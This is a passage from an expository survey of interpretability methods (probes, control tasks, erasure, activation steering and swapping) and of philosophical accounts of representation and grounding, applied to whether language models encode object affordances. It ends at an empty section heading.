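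Sahoo and colleagues then predicted the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They conclude that the separation was due entirely to format.

This conclusion goes too far, because the method would have caused most of the drop even if the model had distinguished the three types of reasoning perfectly. Each type of reasoning corresponds to one benchmark, so subtracting whatever the benchmark predicts gives the three groups almost the same average activation and leaves a linear probe with little to use. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine information, but they leave a milder test, which removes only the number of options and the response length, to future work. The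 probe was still nearly perfect when they compared just the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options can't fully explain the probe's success.

The study does show that when a type of reasoning always coincides with a benchmark, we can't determine from perfect accuracy which of the two a probe detects. An affordance probe would have the same problem if its sentences about openable things came from recipes and the rest came from travel guides. Using the same sentence frames for every object would avoid the problem without any subtraction.

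Subtracting a feature makes more sense when it only partly overlaps with the label. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) removes seven surface features, including word and digit counts, from the activations used to predict whether a solution is correct. It warns that unmeasured features and nonlinear traces of the removed ones may remain, and that some useful meaning may be lost.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of molecules and materials, shows how large those traces can be. It removes the linear information about chemical composition from the models' activations, then tries to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained essentially none of the variation, but a nonlinear probe built from decision trees explained 68% to 95%. If a researcher subtracts word frequency from the activations and then trains a nonlinear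 probe, the probe may therefore still rely on word frequency.

An alternative that leaves the activations unchanged is to measure how far the probe outperforms a classifier that uses only surface differences between examples. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, requires a comparison with the strongest such classifier. For pouring, the classifier could receive the noun's frequency, its category and the length of the sentence.

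### Replies from defenders of probing

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping probes linear, which is that a weighted sum can compute little by itself. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) add in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that important parts of a transformer also read its activations through linear maps, so later parts of the model could use the information a linear probe finds. But their theorem assumes that a feature is linearly readable and derives its geometry from that assumption, so it doesn't show that affordances are linearly readable.

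Restricting probes to weighted sums can also make them miss information in the activations. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network producing the answers. That network got about 95% right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. The restriction does not rule out the other explanations either. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still got 71.2% on random labels, and a weighted sum may be enough to recognise a drink.

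Transfer to new data is better evidence, because a shortcut specific to one dataset should fail on another. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to tell ordinary English sentences from damaged copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On three benchmarks of more natural errors, it separated good sentences from bad ones better than sentence probability did. It usually did so in other languages too. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for sentence probability. The probe did worse than sentence probability at telling plausible events from implausible ones, which supports the claim that it measures grammar and not general oddness.

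The modal difference vectors also transferred to other datasets, but those datasets contained odd sentences too, and a probe that relies on a shortcut will transfer to any dataset that shares it. A stricter test leaves a whole kind of example out of training, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* does with types of error. For pouring, a probe could be trained on drinks and sauces and then tested on powders.

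Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They treat probing as an estimate of *mutual information*, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label T that the activation R removes:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty before we see the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. An imperfect probe underestimates the information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorisation should count against a probe, since people memorise words too, and someone who knows that people pour sand has presumably learned it as a fact about sand.

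But the argument implies that we would learn only about language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the model. A model practically never gives two different sentences the same activations, so a perfect probe could work out the original sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence itself.

Pimentel and colleagues measure how much information context adds by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the same word and calculating the loss. Suppose the chest is locked in half of our sentences. The fixed vector for "chest" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the chest is locked. If a probe on the activations leaves 0.3 bits, context has contributed 0.7 bits. They tested BERT on eleven languages. It provided more information about parts of speech than fixed vectors did in only five of them. For grammatical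 relations, it provided more in all eleven, but by at most about 12%.

Pimentel and colleagues say that researchers should define ease of extraction rigorously and study it instead of arguing about the size of probes. Description length is one way to define it. Ease of extraction matters for affordances because a classifier with enough labels could learn from the word "chest" alone that people open chests, whatever model it was attached to. A more informative test is whether a model's activations make it easy to classify a decanter correctly when the labels cover only other objects.

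### Controls for an affordance probe

A study that uses a probe to look for affordances should report:

- scores on new objects and, for verb–noun pairs, on new verbs and on squares made from new words
- the same probe's score on random labels if the test nouns also occur in training, or on labels shuffled within each object if it predicts states
- its score on a random network and on fixed word vectors
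- its description length, or at least its accuracy with different amounts of training data
- the score of a classifier that receives only category, word frequency and sentence format
- results for exceptions such as sand and lakes, and for sentences from another source
- for states, its score when it reads the tokens of a different object, which in TextWorld was almost as high as with the right one

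## Intervention tests of whether models use what probes read

A high probe score doesn't show that a model uses what the probe reads. To test this, researchers change the model's activations while it processes a text and check whether its output changes as they predicted.

### Readable but idle

Suppose the activation for "chest" had only two entries, one for how heavy the chest is and one for whether it is locked. If the later layers multiplied the first entry by 3 and the second by 0, the second entry would not affect the model's output. A probe with its own weights, (0, 1), would still read that entry without error.

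A transformer's activations can hold information that the model no longer uses, because each layer adds its results to the activations instead of replacing them. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) also cites a study by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require.

There are three common ways to test for use. *Swapping* replaces an activation with one from another text. We could run "the locked chest" and "the open chest" through a model, for example, and put the second activation for "chest" in place of the first. *Adding* moves the activation h along a direction v, which may come from a probe or from the average difference between two groups of texts:

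h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the distance. Researchers usually call this *steering*. *Erasing* removes the part of h that lies along a probe's weights w:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), h · w is 4 and w · w is 2, so erasing subtracts (4/2)w = (2, 2) from h and leaves (1, −1). After erasing, the dot product of w with the activation is 0 for this text and any other, so this probe can no longer tell the texts apart.

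### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property in what is left. They therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on the remainder until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

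Removing anything from an activation might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions. Intact BERT got 94% of the words right in this test because the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions removed | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
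|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical role | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| word class, 45 kinds | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| word class, 12 kinds | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| end of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probe identified the starts and ends of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Erasing information about the 12 word classes harmed prediction much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with importance for word prediction, although six is a very small sample.

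The large drop for grammatical role is weak evidence that BERT uses this information. The erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 word classes but only to 74% for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had also removed other information.

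BERT also made some use of phrase boundaries. It is trained to fill in hidden words, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the words, its accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing phrase starts from the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may also use the boundaries in earlier layers, which editing only the last layer can't reveal.

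### Two empty beakers

Li and colleagues used swapping in their task with seven beakers, where a beaker's contents determine what one can do with it. Nobody can drain an empty beaker. They used computer-generated instructions for this test, so that a program could check the models' output, and fine-tuned BART and T5 on text of the same kind. The experiment had four steps:

1. One text describes the seven beakers and ends with an instruction to drain everything from beaker 1. A second text starts with the same description but drains beaker 2.
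2. The encoder processes both texts. Its activations can draw on later words, so the activations for "the second beaker has 2 green" differ between the texts even though the words are identical.
3. The researchers take the activations from the first text and replace the eight that describe beaker 2 with their counterparts from the second text.
4. The decoder writes the next instruction from this mixture.

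No real text produced the mixture. If the decoder relies on the activations to determine what each beaker contains, it should treat both as empty and avoid drain, pour or mix instructions that involve either. The table shows the percentage of generated instructions that would be acceptable if beaker 1, beaker 2 or both were empty.

| Model and activations | Beaker 1 empty | Beaker 2 empty | Both empty |
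|---|---|---|---|
| BART, first text | 96.2 | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| BART, second text | 24.1 | 87.7 | 16.1 |
| BART, mixture | 86.7 | 64.8 | 57.7 |
| T5, first text | 93.0 | 40.8 | 37.9 |
| T5, second text | 37.9 | 87.2 | 29.1 |
| T5, mixture | 86.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |

In T5, the swap raised the share of instructions compatible with an empty beaker 2 from 40.8% to 84.5%, close to the 87.2% for text that actually emptied it. In BART, it closed about two-thirds of the corresponding gap. The swap also had an unwanted side effect, as both models used beaker 1 more often than before even though the activations for that beaker had not been changed.

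This is close to a test of affordances, because the edit changed which actions the models treated as available for one particular object in its current state. A list of typical verbs for "beaker" could not have produced this result.

Li and colleagues swapped all of the model's activations for eight tokens, over 6,000 numbers, rather than only the direction their probe reads. The result shows that the decoder uses something in those activations that depends on whether the beaker is empty. The decoder could, for example, be using a feature that means "recently drained" while the probe reads something else. Emptying beaker 2 by pouring its contents elsewhere would help distinguish these possibilities.

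The only baselines were the two unedited texts. A useful control would insert the activations for beaker 2 from a text that drains beaker 3 and leaves beaker 2 full. If the decoder still avoided beaker 2, the swap itself would be causing the effect, rather than information that beaker 2 is empty.

Li and colleagues also leave open whether the models' mistakes come from errors in the encoded state. Their probe could be used to check this without editing that state. In the original, human-written texts, 63% of the BART probe's errors about beakers were predictions of "empty", and Li and colleagues suspect that this makes the model too cautious. If they are right, BART should avoid the beakers that the probe wrongly reads as empty.

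### Steering towards the impossible

Lepori and colleagues used their modal difference vectors to steer two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote 30 sentence beginnings, such as "Someone fixed the car with a", and added the vector for improbable, impossible or inconceivable events at every token while the model continued the sentence. They tried multiplying the vectors by 3 and 5 and preferred the results with 5. For each beginning, they took the five likeliest next tokens and let the model extend each by four more tokens.

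The table shows some of the endings:

| Vector added | "Someone fixed the car with a" (Gemma) | "Someone hit the ball with a" (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| none | hammer and a screwdriver, new engine | bat, golf club |
| improbable | piece of wood, rubber band | golf club, baseball bat |
| impossible | broken mirror, 3D printer | boat, golf course |
| inconceivable | smile, good team | hammer, baseball |

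The first set is close to what the vectors were meant to produce. The second fails in its last row, because hitting a ball with a hammer is conceivable. Some of the better examples are also doubtful. With the "impossible" vector, Gemma's output described measuring furniture with a laser or a camera, which people can do.

Lepori and colleagues measured the endings' *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the unsteered model gives them. No human raters judged the endings. In both models, surprisal was lowest without steering and rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, the same order as for the sentences in *Shades of Zero*.

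This is weak evidence that the vectors change plausibility specifically. Any disturbance that makes a model write badly also raises surprisal, and one of Gemma's "inconceivable" endings was a string of formatting code. The order could also come from the size of the vectors. Nonsensical sentences may differ more from ordinary ones than improbable sentences do, which would make the vector for inconceivable events longer and more disruptive at the same multiplier. Lepori and colleagues did not report steering with random vectors and describe the evidence as preliminary.

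Still, many of the beginnings name an action and leave the tool to be filled in, so the experiment is about what people can do with things. A proper test would also need raters to judge which endings are possible, and a comparison with endings produced by random vectors of the same lengths.

### Above, below and behind

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama 3.2 3B represents sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly from the model's activations. The researchers then reduced the activations to three dimensions, found a direction in this space for each of six relations, and added one of these directions to the last token's activation just before the model said where the object was. They tried this 100 times per relation and counted a try as successful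 if the model named the relation they had added.

| Relation | Success |
|---|---|
| above | 100% |
| below | 100% |
| left | 100% |
| right | 79% |
| in front | 62% |
| behind | 5% |

A probe can evidently read "behind" from the model's activations, but adding the "behind" direction hardly ever makes the model say the word. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is several tokens long, but this doesn't directly explain why steering fails for "behind", which is a single word. The reduction to three dimensions may have contributed. In the reduced space at layer 24, "in front" and "behind" are almost exact opposites, while in the full activations they are nearly unrelated (a cosine of 0.11, compared with 0.96 for left and right). A direction that looks right in the reduced space could therefore miss much of what distinguishes "behind".

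The perfect scores are also weak evidence that steering changed the model's representation of where the cup is. The edit came just before the answer, and the answer was the name of the relation, so the direction for "above" may simply have made the word "above" more likely. The representation need not have changed. A more demanding test would check whether steering that puts the cup below the table, instead of on it, also leads the model to answer that someone has to bend down to reach it. The main results include no comparison with random directions.

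### Choosing a software tool

AI systems act on the world by calling software tools, such as one that looks up the weather or one that sends an email. Picking a tool for a request is a bit like picking a verb for an object, although the prompt lists the available tools. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, recorded the activation at the end of two or three requests for each tool and averaged them to get a *tool vector*. To switch a model from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple of the difference:

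h′ = h + α(b − a)

This is an average difference, like the affordance vector and the modal difference vectors. In the main test, 15 tools gave 210 ordered pairs. With α at 0.7, steering made eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters call the intended tool in 56% to 78% of the pairs. Without steering, the models called that tool in at most 1% of the pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of the 210 pairs in any layer tested, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its length.

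Some models also adapted the rest of the call to fit the new tool. When steering switched a request for Apple's stock price from the stock tool to the search tool, Gemma 3 4B replaced the ticker symbol "AAPL" with the query "Apple stock price". Wu and colleagues found similar changes when they gave a model the new tool's name without steering, so the name alone may cause these changes.

Steering might do no more than insert a name. A model's output layer has a vector u for every token and scores the token by the dot product u · h. Adding αu to h raises that score by α(u · u) in any text. For example, with u = (1, 2) and α = 0.5, the score rises by 2.5. A steering vector with a large enough component along u will therefore produce the word without affecting how the model decides on a tool.

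The two published accounts of this work differ on how much of the steering effect comes from u, the vector for the first token of the tool's name. An abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* for ICML 2026 attributes nearly all of it to u and reports that the rest of the steering vector had almost no effect on the choice of tool. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues compared u with the full steering vector layer by layer in three models. Near the last layer, u worked at least as well, but in the middle layers the full vector switched more calls. Most of its effect in those layers remained after they removed the part aligned with the output layer. So part of the choice seems to happen before the model settles on a word.

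The abstract also gives higher success rates, 93% to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Four of the tools have names that start with "get", and a model steered towards "get_news" may write "get" and then complete it as "get_weather". The revised paper counts this as a failure, but it would be a success if only the first token were scored.

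Steering could not separate tools with very similar functions. It never switched a call between "send_email" and "send_message". On ToolBench, a collection of real tools, it usually reached the right subject area, such as finance, but the right tool only about a third of the time. An affordance vector for "open" might likewise work just as well for "unlock" and "unwrap".

Wu and colleagues also found that unedited activations predict mistakes. Models made more wrong tool calls when a request was roughly equally close to two tool vectors (an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models). This is only a correlation, but unlike steering, it concerns the models' ordinary behaviour.

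### Readable but not steerable, and the reverse

*Structured but Silent* found the gap described earlier between Llama's probes and its own answers in all four models it tested. The probes got all three labels for what a query requires right in 92.5% to 94.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% to 69.5% for the models' own answers. The paper states that its experiments don't test whether the models use the information the probes read to select tools.

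The model may not use the information the probe reads, but the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy when asked for the label doesn't show this, because a model may use a distinction without being able to name it. For example, one label records whether a request would change something in the world, as booking a hotel would and finding one would not. A model could reliably choose the right tool for each request and still do badly when asked to label them. One could test whether the model uses the information by adding the probe's direction to its activations and checking whether "find a hotel" then leads to a booking.

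*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found cases where steering worked although the answer was not readable. Nadaf tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its plural, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, he subtracted the average activation after 15 incorrect worked examples from the average after 15 correct ones. Adding the result, called a *function vector*, makes a model perform the task without the examples.

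To test whether the answer could already be read from earlier layers, Nadaf used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to those layers' activations. Nadaf counted the answer as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases at some layer, and the task as steerable if steering produced the right answer in more than 10% of cases. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens failed. The reverse happened in only 3, all with Mistral models.

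The comparison somewhat favours steering. Nadaf reports the best result over many layers and values of α, and the function vector supplies information from 30 worked examples that the unsteered model never receives. The logit lens also finds an answer only in the form that the output layer uses, while a trained probe can find it in other forms, so the results don't show that models can be steered by information no probe could read.

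A vector can trigger an ability without containing the answer. When Nadaf passed function vectors through the output layer, even those that steered with over 90% accuracy produced unrelated tokens. The vectors worked best in early layers, while the answers became readable only in late ones. A vector that makes a model write about opening things might similarly work by setting a topic rather than by changing what the model has encoded about a chest.

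In *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, Buehler (2026) looked for knowledge of physical laws in a small Gemma 4 model. Activations for prompts about the same mechanism formed clusters, but comparing the numbers in the prompts explained the clusters as well as knowledge of physics did. Buehler then compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a physical quantity went up or down. The change in activations matched the direction of the law for 39 of 40 laws, while controls based only on wording were near chance. Interventions shifted the answer probabilities as predicted in all 12 cases tested.

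This design would work well for studying affordances. Two texts that differ only in whether a key turned left or right in a lock would share their objects, topic and most of their words, so the difference between their activations should reflect little besides the state of the lock.

### What a successful edit shows

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal to answer harmful requests to compare the claims that different kinds of evidence support. If a probe at one layer predicts refusal, refusal is readable at that layer. If an edit at that layer produces refusal, edits there change refusal under the conditions tested. That edit doesn't show that the model normally refuses by this route, or that the edit will work on new kinds of request.

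An edit can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Lepori and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 5, which moves an activation five times as far as the average difference between a plausible and an implausible sentence. They also computed the vectors at the full stop but added them at every token. A model's response to such an edit may be weak evidence of how it processes ordinary sentences. Swapping activations is safer because each one comes from a real text, although the combination may still be new.

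Because the vector is an average difference, it includes everything else that tends to differ between the two groups of texts. If the stories about locked chests are also gloomier, adding the vector will make the model's writing gloomier, and a gloomy character may be less likely to open a chest.

Failed edits are also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues note that accurate probes sometimes provide directions that don't reliably steer the model. The model may not use what the probe reads, but it may also store the same information elsewhere, or use it in a layer before the edit.

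Random directions are the minimum control for any of these tests, and they need to match the real edit closely:

- For adding, the random vectors should have the same length as the real one, and researchers should add them at the same layer and tokens and score the output in the same way.
- For erasing, they should remove the same number of directions.
- There should be many random vectors, so that we can see how often one of them does as well as the real one by luck.

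However, this control is fairly easy to pass. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so a random vector has only a small component along any particular direction the model uses. Almost any meaningful vector may therefore have a larger effect than a random one.

Harder comparisons use directions that affect the model for other reasons. These can be difference vectors between unrelated groups, such as sentences about kitchens and sentences about gardens, or the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. The output layer's vector for the expected word is also a good choice, as the study of tool choice showed. For swaps, the equivalent is an activation from a different text in which the object's state is the same.

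### Verb–object affordances

None of these studies edits a model's encoding of which actions a particular object permits and then checks which verbs the model uses with that object. The beaker experiment comes closest in design, but its world contains only beakers and three kinds of action, and the models had special training on it. The modal vectors cover everyday actions and objects, but they concern how plausible a whole event is.

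A direct test could start with nouns for things people open, such as "jar" and "suitcase", and things they don't, such as "brick" and "spoon". Subtracting the second group's average activation from the first's gives a direction for "can be opened". We could add this direction to the activation at "brick" in "She picked up the brick and", and see whether "opened it" becomes more likely. The edit should be in a middle layer and at the noun, so that it can't work just by directly raising the next word's score.

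The change should also be specific. Adding the "can be poured" direction should make "poured it" more likely without affecting "opened it", and adding the "can be opened" direction should do the reverse. If each direction made both phrases more likely, the directions would probably be making the model accept odd sentences in general. Erasing the "can be opened" direction at "jar" should lower the probability of "opened it" more than erasing a random direction does.

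For a locked chest, the intervention should change whether the model represents the chest as locked, rather than the noun's usual affordances. We would compute a direction from sentences about locked and unlocked containers and erase it from the model's activations on "The chest was locked. She". If the model uses what the probe reads, "lifted the lid" should become more likely relative to "looked for the key". The same edit should change little in a story that describes the chest as made of oak and doesn't mention a lock.

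## What it takes to represent an affordance

If erasing the "can be opened" direction at "jar" made a model less likely to write "opened it", we would know that the model uses this direction, but not yet that the direction represents the fact that someone can open the jar. In machine learning, people often call any activation a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually mean a state that stands for something and helps explain why a system succeeds or fails. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes ways to test for representation in this stronger sense experimentally.

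### Harding's criteria

On Harding's account, a model's activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She takes the criteria from existing theories and calls them building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. She leaves open whether any model meets them.

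Li and colleagues' beakers are a good test case, because replacing a beaker's activations with those of an empty one changed which instructions the models wrote. To show that the activations contain information about whether a given beaker is empty, we need a probe that uses them to predict this well in new texts.

To show that the model uses this information, we need an edit that makes the probe less certain whether the beaker is empty but barely changes other probes' predictions about other things, such as the contents of the next beaker. If the model's instructions then get worse, it was using the information. The work on erasing grammar from BERT showed that making a single probe less certain isn't enough, so Harding requires the edit to work on every successful probe that reads the activations in a way the later layers plausibly could. She says that identifying those probes is an open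 problem.

The test for misrepresentation uses the same probes to shift the activation towards the correct answer. If the output improves, the activation had misrepresented the beaker. Harding imagines a case in which BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If it does so because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb, shifting the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

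The swap between beaker texts is evidence of use, but Harding points out that all such swaps assume that the model encoded the source text correctly and that the two activations differ only in the property being tested. If the model encoded both texts incorrectly, swapping their activations won't show what it would have done with a correct one.

### Error and failure to encode

Suppose beaker 2 is drained in a text, and the model then generates an instruction to pour beaker 2 into beaker 3. This mistake could have several causes. The table shows three invented cases, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to "empty". The probe's uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

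| p | Uncertainty | Likely cause of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.14 | The encoding is right, and the later layers go wrong. |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | The model has failed to encode whether the beaker is empty. |
| 0.03 | 0.19 | The model has encoded the beaker as full. |

Harding measures the information an activation carries by how certain the probe is, whether or not the probe is right. By this measure, the activation in the last row carries almost as much information as the one in the first row.

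Only the last row clearly shows an error by the model, and only if raising p makes the model stop pouring from beaker 2. If raising p changes nothing, the probe may be wrong instead.

Harding's formal test is less strict than this. It counts an activation as a misrepresentation whenever moving it towards the truth improves the output, which would probably happen in the middle row too. She distinguishes error from failure to encode only for the activations as a whole. If they carry no information about emptiness in any text, the model doesn't represent emptiness, so it can't misrepresent it. To tell error from failure to encode in a single text, we have to add the condition that the probe is confident and wrong.

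Li and colleagues did not try to correct activations in this way, but they could start with the beakers that their BART probe wrongly classified as empty. Shifting their activations towards "not empty" should make BART use the beakers again.

Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is necessary. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) holds that nothing is a representation unless it can be wrong. Carrying information doesn't guarantee the possibility of error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that Fred Dretske used "information" in a sense that rules out error, so that smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Harding uses the word in a statistical sense, so activations can correlate with emptiness across thousands of texts and still be wrong in a few.

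*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses criteria similar to the first two but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. In the beaker example, a model may write a bad instruction even though it encodes beaker 2 correctly, or encode beaker 2 wrongly and still write a good instruction that uses only beaker 5.

Without a standard of error, it is hard to say what a state represents. Suppose a state occurs with empty beakers and sometimes with beakers that have one unit left. It may represent "empty" and be wrong when one unit is left, or it may represent "empty or nearly empty" and always be right.

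### Empty or impossible to drain

Even if the beaker encoding meets all three criteria, it may not represent an affordance. In Li and colleagues' texts, a beaker is empty exactly when nobody can drain it. Probes for "empty" and "cannot be drained" would have identical labels, and any edit that changed one property would change the other. Harding accepts that when we can't change one property without the other, there may be no fact about which the activations represent.

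Adding sealed beakers to the texts would separate the two:

| Beaker | Empty? | Can someone drain it? |
|---|---|---|
| open, with two units of green | no | yes |
| open, with nothing in it | yes | no |
| sealed, with two units of green | no | no |

A researcher could train a probe on the empty and full beakers and then test it on the sealed ones. If the probe groups the sealed beakers with the empty ones, it detects something close to an affordance, but if it groups them with the full ones, it detects the contents.

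The model could give the second result and still use the affordance, because it might store the contents and the seal separately and combine them only when it writes an instruction.

### Words or things

So far we have assumed that the encoding is about beakers, but it could be about words, for example about which verbs tend to follow "the second beaker" after "drain". Similarly, a vector from which we can read that people open chests could be about chests or about the habit of writing "open" near "chest".

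Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*, after Stevan Harnad's older question of how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything without a person to interpret them. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. *Referential* grounding connects "chest" to actual chests. *Relational* grounding connects it to other words, such as "lid", and *sensorimotor* grounding connects it to sights and movements, such as the feel of lifting a lid. *Communicative* grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by "chest", and *epistemic* grounding links the word to a store of facts. They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them connects to the world.

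The argument that these systems represent words rather than objects starts from how they learn. Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec's vectors approximate a table of word counts, so we can explain the vector for "chest" completely without mentioning chests. Bender and Koller use a thought experiment, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell, to argue that sensible output doesn't change this. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegrams. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It may give good advice about coconuts, but it has never come across one, and its signals intuitively mean something only to the castaways.

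*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* adds that words are ambiguous and that the speaker's intentions determine what they refer to. When a surgeon writes "I opened the chest", for example, "chest" refers to part of a body because she intends it to. The paper argues that language models lack such intentions, because a system trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to.

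The claim about training is too strong if "information" is meant in the statistical sense. If chests were solid blocks, people would write about them differently, so the text does carry information about chests. But neither a correlation of this kind nor a match in structure amounts to reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study in which GPT-3, after seeing a few examples, gave roughly correct numerical codes for colours it hadn't been shown. They don't count this as reference by itself, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things. For the same reason, positions on a vector scale don't refer to sizes just because the scale puts animals roughly in order of size.

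Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise two conditions for a state to be about something in the world in a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must have acquired the state *because* it carries that information. Their example from biology is neurons that detect edges in a visual scene. Evolution kept these neurons because they respond to edges, which gives them the function of detecting edges, so it is an error when one fires without an edge.

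Language models get their information through people, as we do for much of what we know. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about uranium because they learned the word from others, who had learned it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can be another link in this chain.

The second part is harder, because a model's immediate task is next-token prediction, and a wrong prediction is only an error about text. Their main answer is fine-tuning with human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted rankings. If an answer about pouring sand is ranked lower because it is false, training will tend to keep the internal states that represent sand accurately. They argue, more tentatively,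 that next-token prediction alone can have this effect in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps to predict the next move.

The systems that researchers have searched for affordances vary widely in how well they meet this standard. Word2vec fails the second condition because its training rewards only telling real word pairs from random ones. BART and T5 in the beaker task are closer to the board-game case, because tracking the beakers helps them predict the next instruction. In the test with computer-generated instructions, though, the encoding could at most be about simulated beakers. Chatbots fine-tuned for truthfulness are the best candidates for systems that represent affordances.

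Even their claim leaves open what these states have the function of tracking. Raters reward answers that match their beliefs, and the second model rewards answers it predicts raters will prefer. If most raters wrongly believe that an action is possible, training will favour states that match that belief. The same training history would then let us say either that the states have the function of tracking what is possible and training went wrong, or that they have the function of tracking what raters believe.

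Wojciech Kryszak objects in a comment on the blog post that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that it behaves successfully, and asks what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that there is little, since they say that content doesn't require a mind or understanding. That makes their conclusion easier to defend but less interesting. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. For affordances, reference would at least determine what counts as a mistake. A state that represents mountains as movable is wrong when nothing can move them, but if the state is about the word "mountain", it is wrong only if people don't write "move mountains".

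### Observations that would separate the readings

Cases in which writing and reality come apart are the most useful:

| Case | Prediction if the state follows common verb–noun pairs | Prediction if it follows what is possible |
|---|---|---|
| moving a mountain (often written, not possible) | possible | impossible |
| standing on a suitcase (seldom written, possible) | impossible | possible |
| pouring water from a jug after the text says it has frozen | possible | impossible |

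The affordance query belongs in the middle column because it returned "install" and "reboot" for "apple". The modal difference vectors fit the last column better, since they ranked a traveler funding research above a microscope funding research. To complete the case, researchers would have to show by intervention that the model uses the same state to determine what a character can do.

Such results could rule out the idea that a state follows verb–noun pairs, but no output could count against the broader idea that it follows some more complicated pattern in text, because everything a text-only model learns comes from patterns in text. The remaining dispute is about theories of content, in particular whether a system's training history can make its states about things outside the text. A state may also both follow a pattern in text and be about something outside it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the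 World* (2026) treats the relation between referential and relational grounding as the most important part of the problem.

In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention the possibility that a model's states are about the world but don't match human concepts. A state that helps with pouring might cover most liquids, some powders and a few crowds, because people write about crowds pouring out of stadiums. The output of a probe trained on human labels would match this state most of the time, but the label "can be poured" would still misdescribe it.

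### The ecological objection

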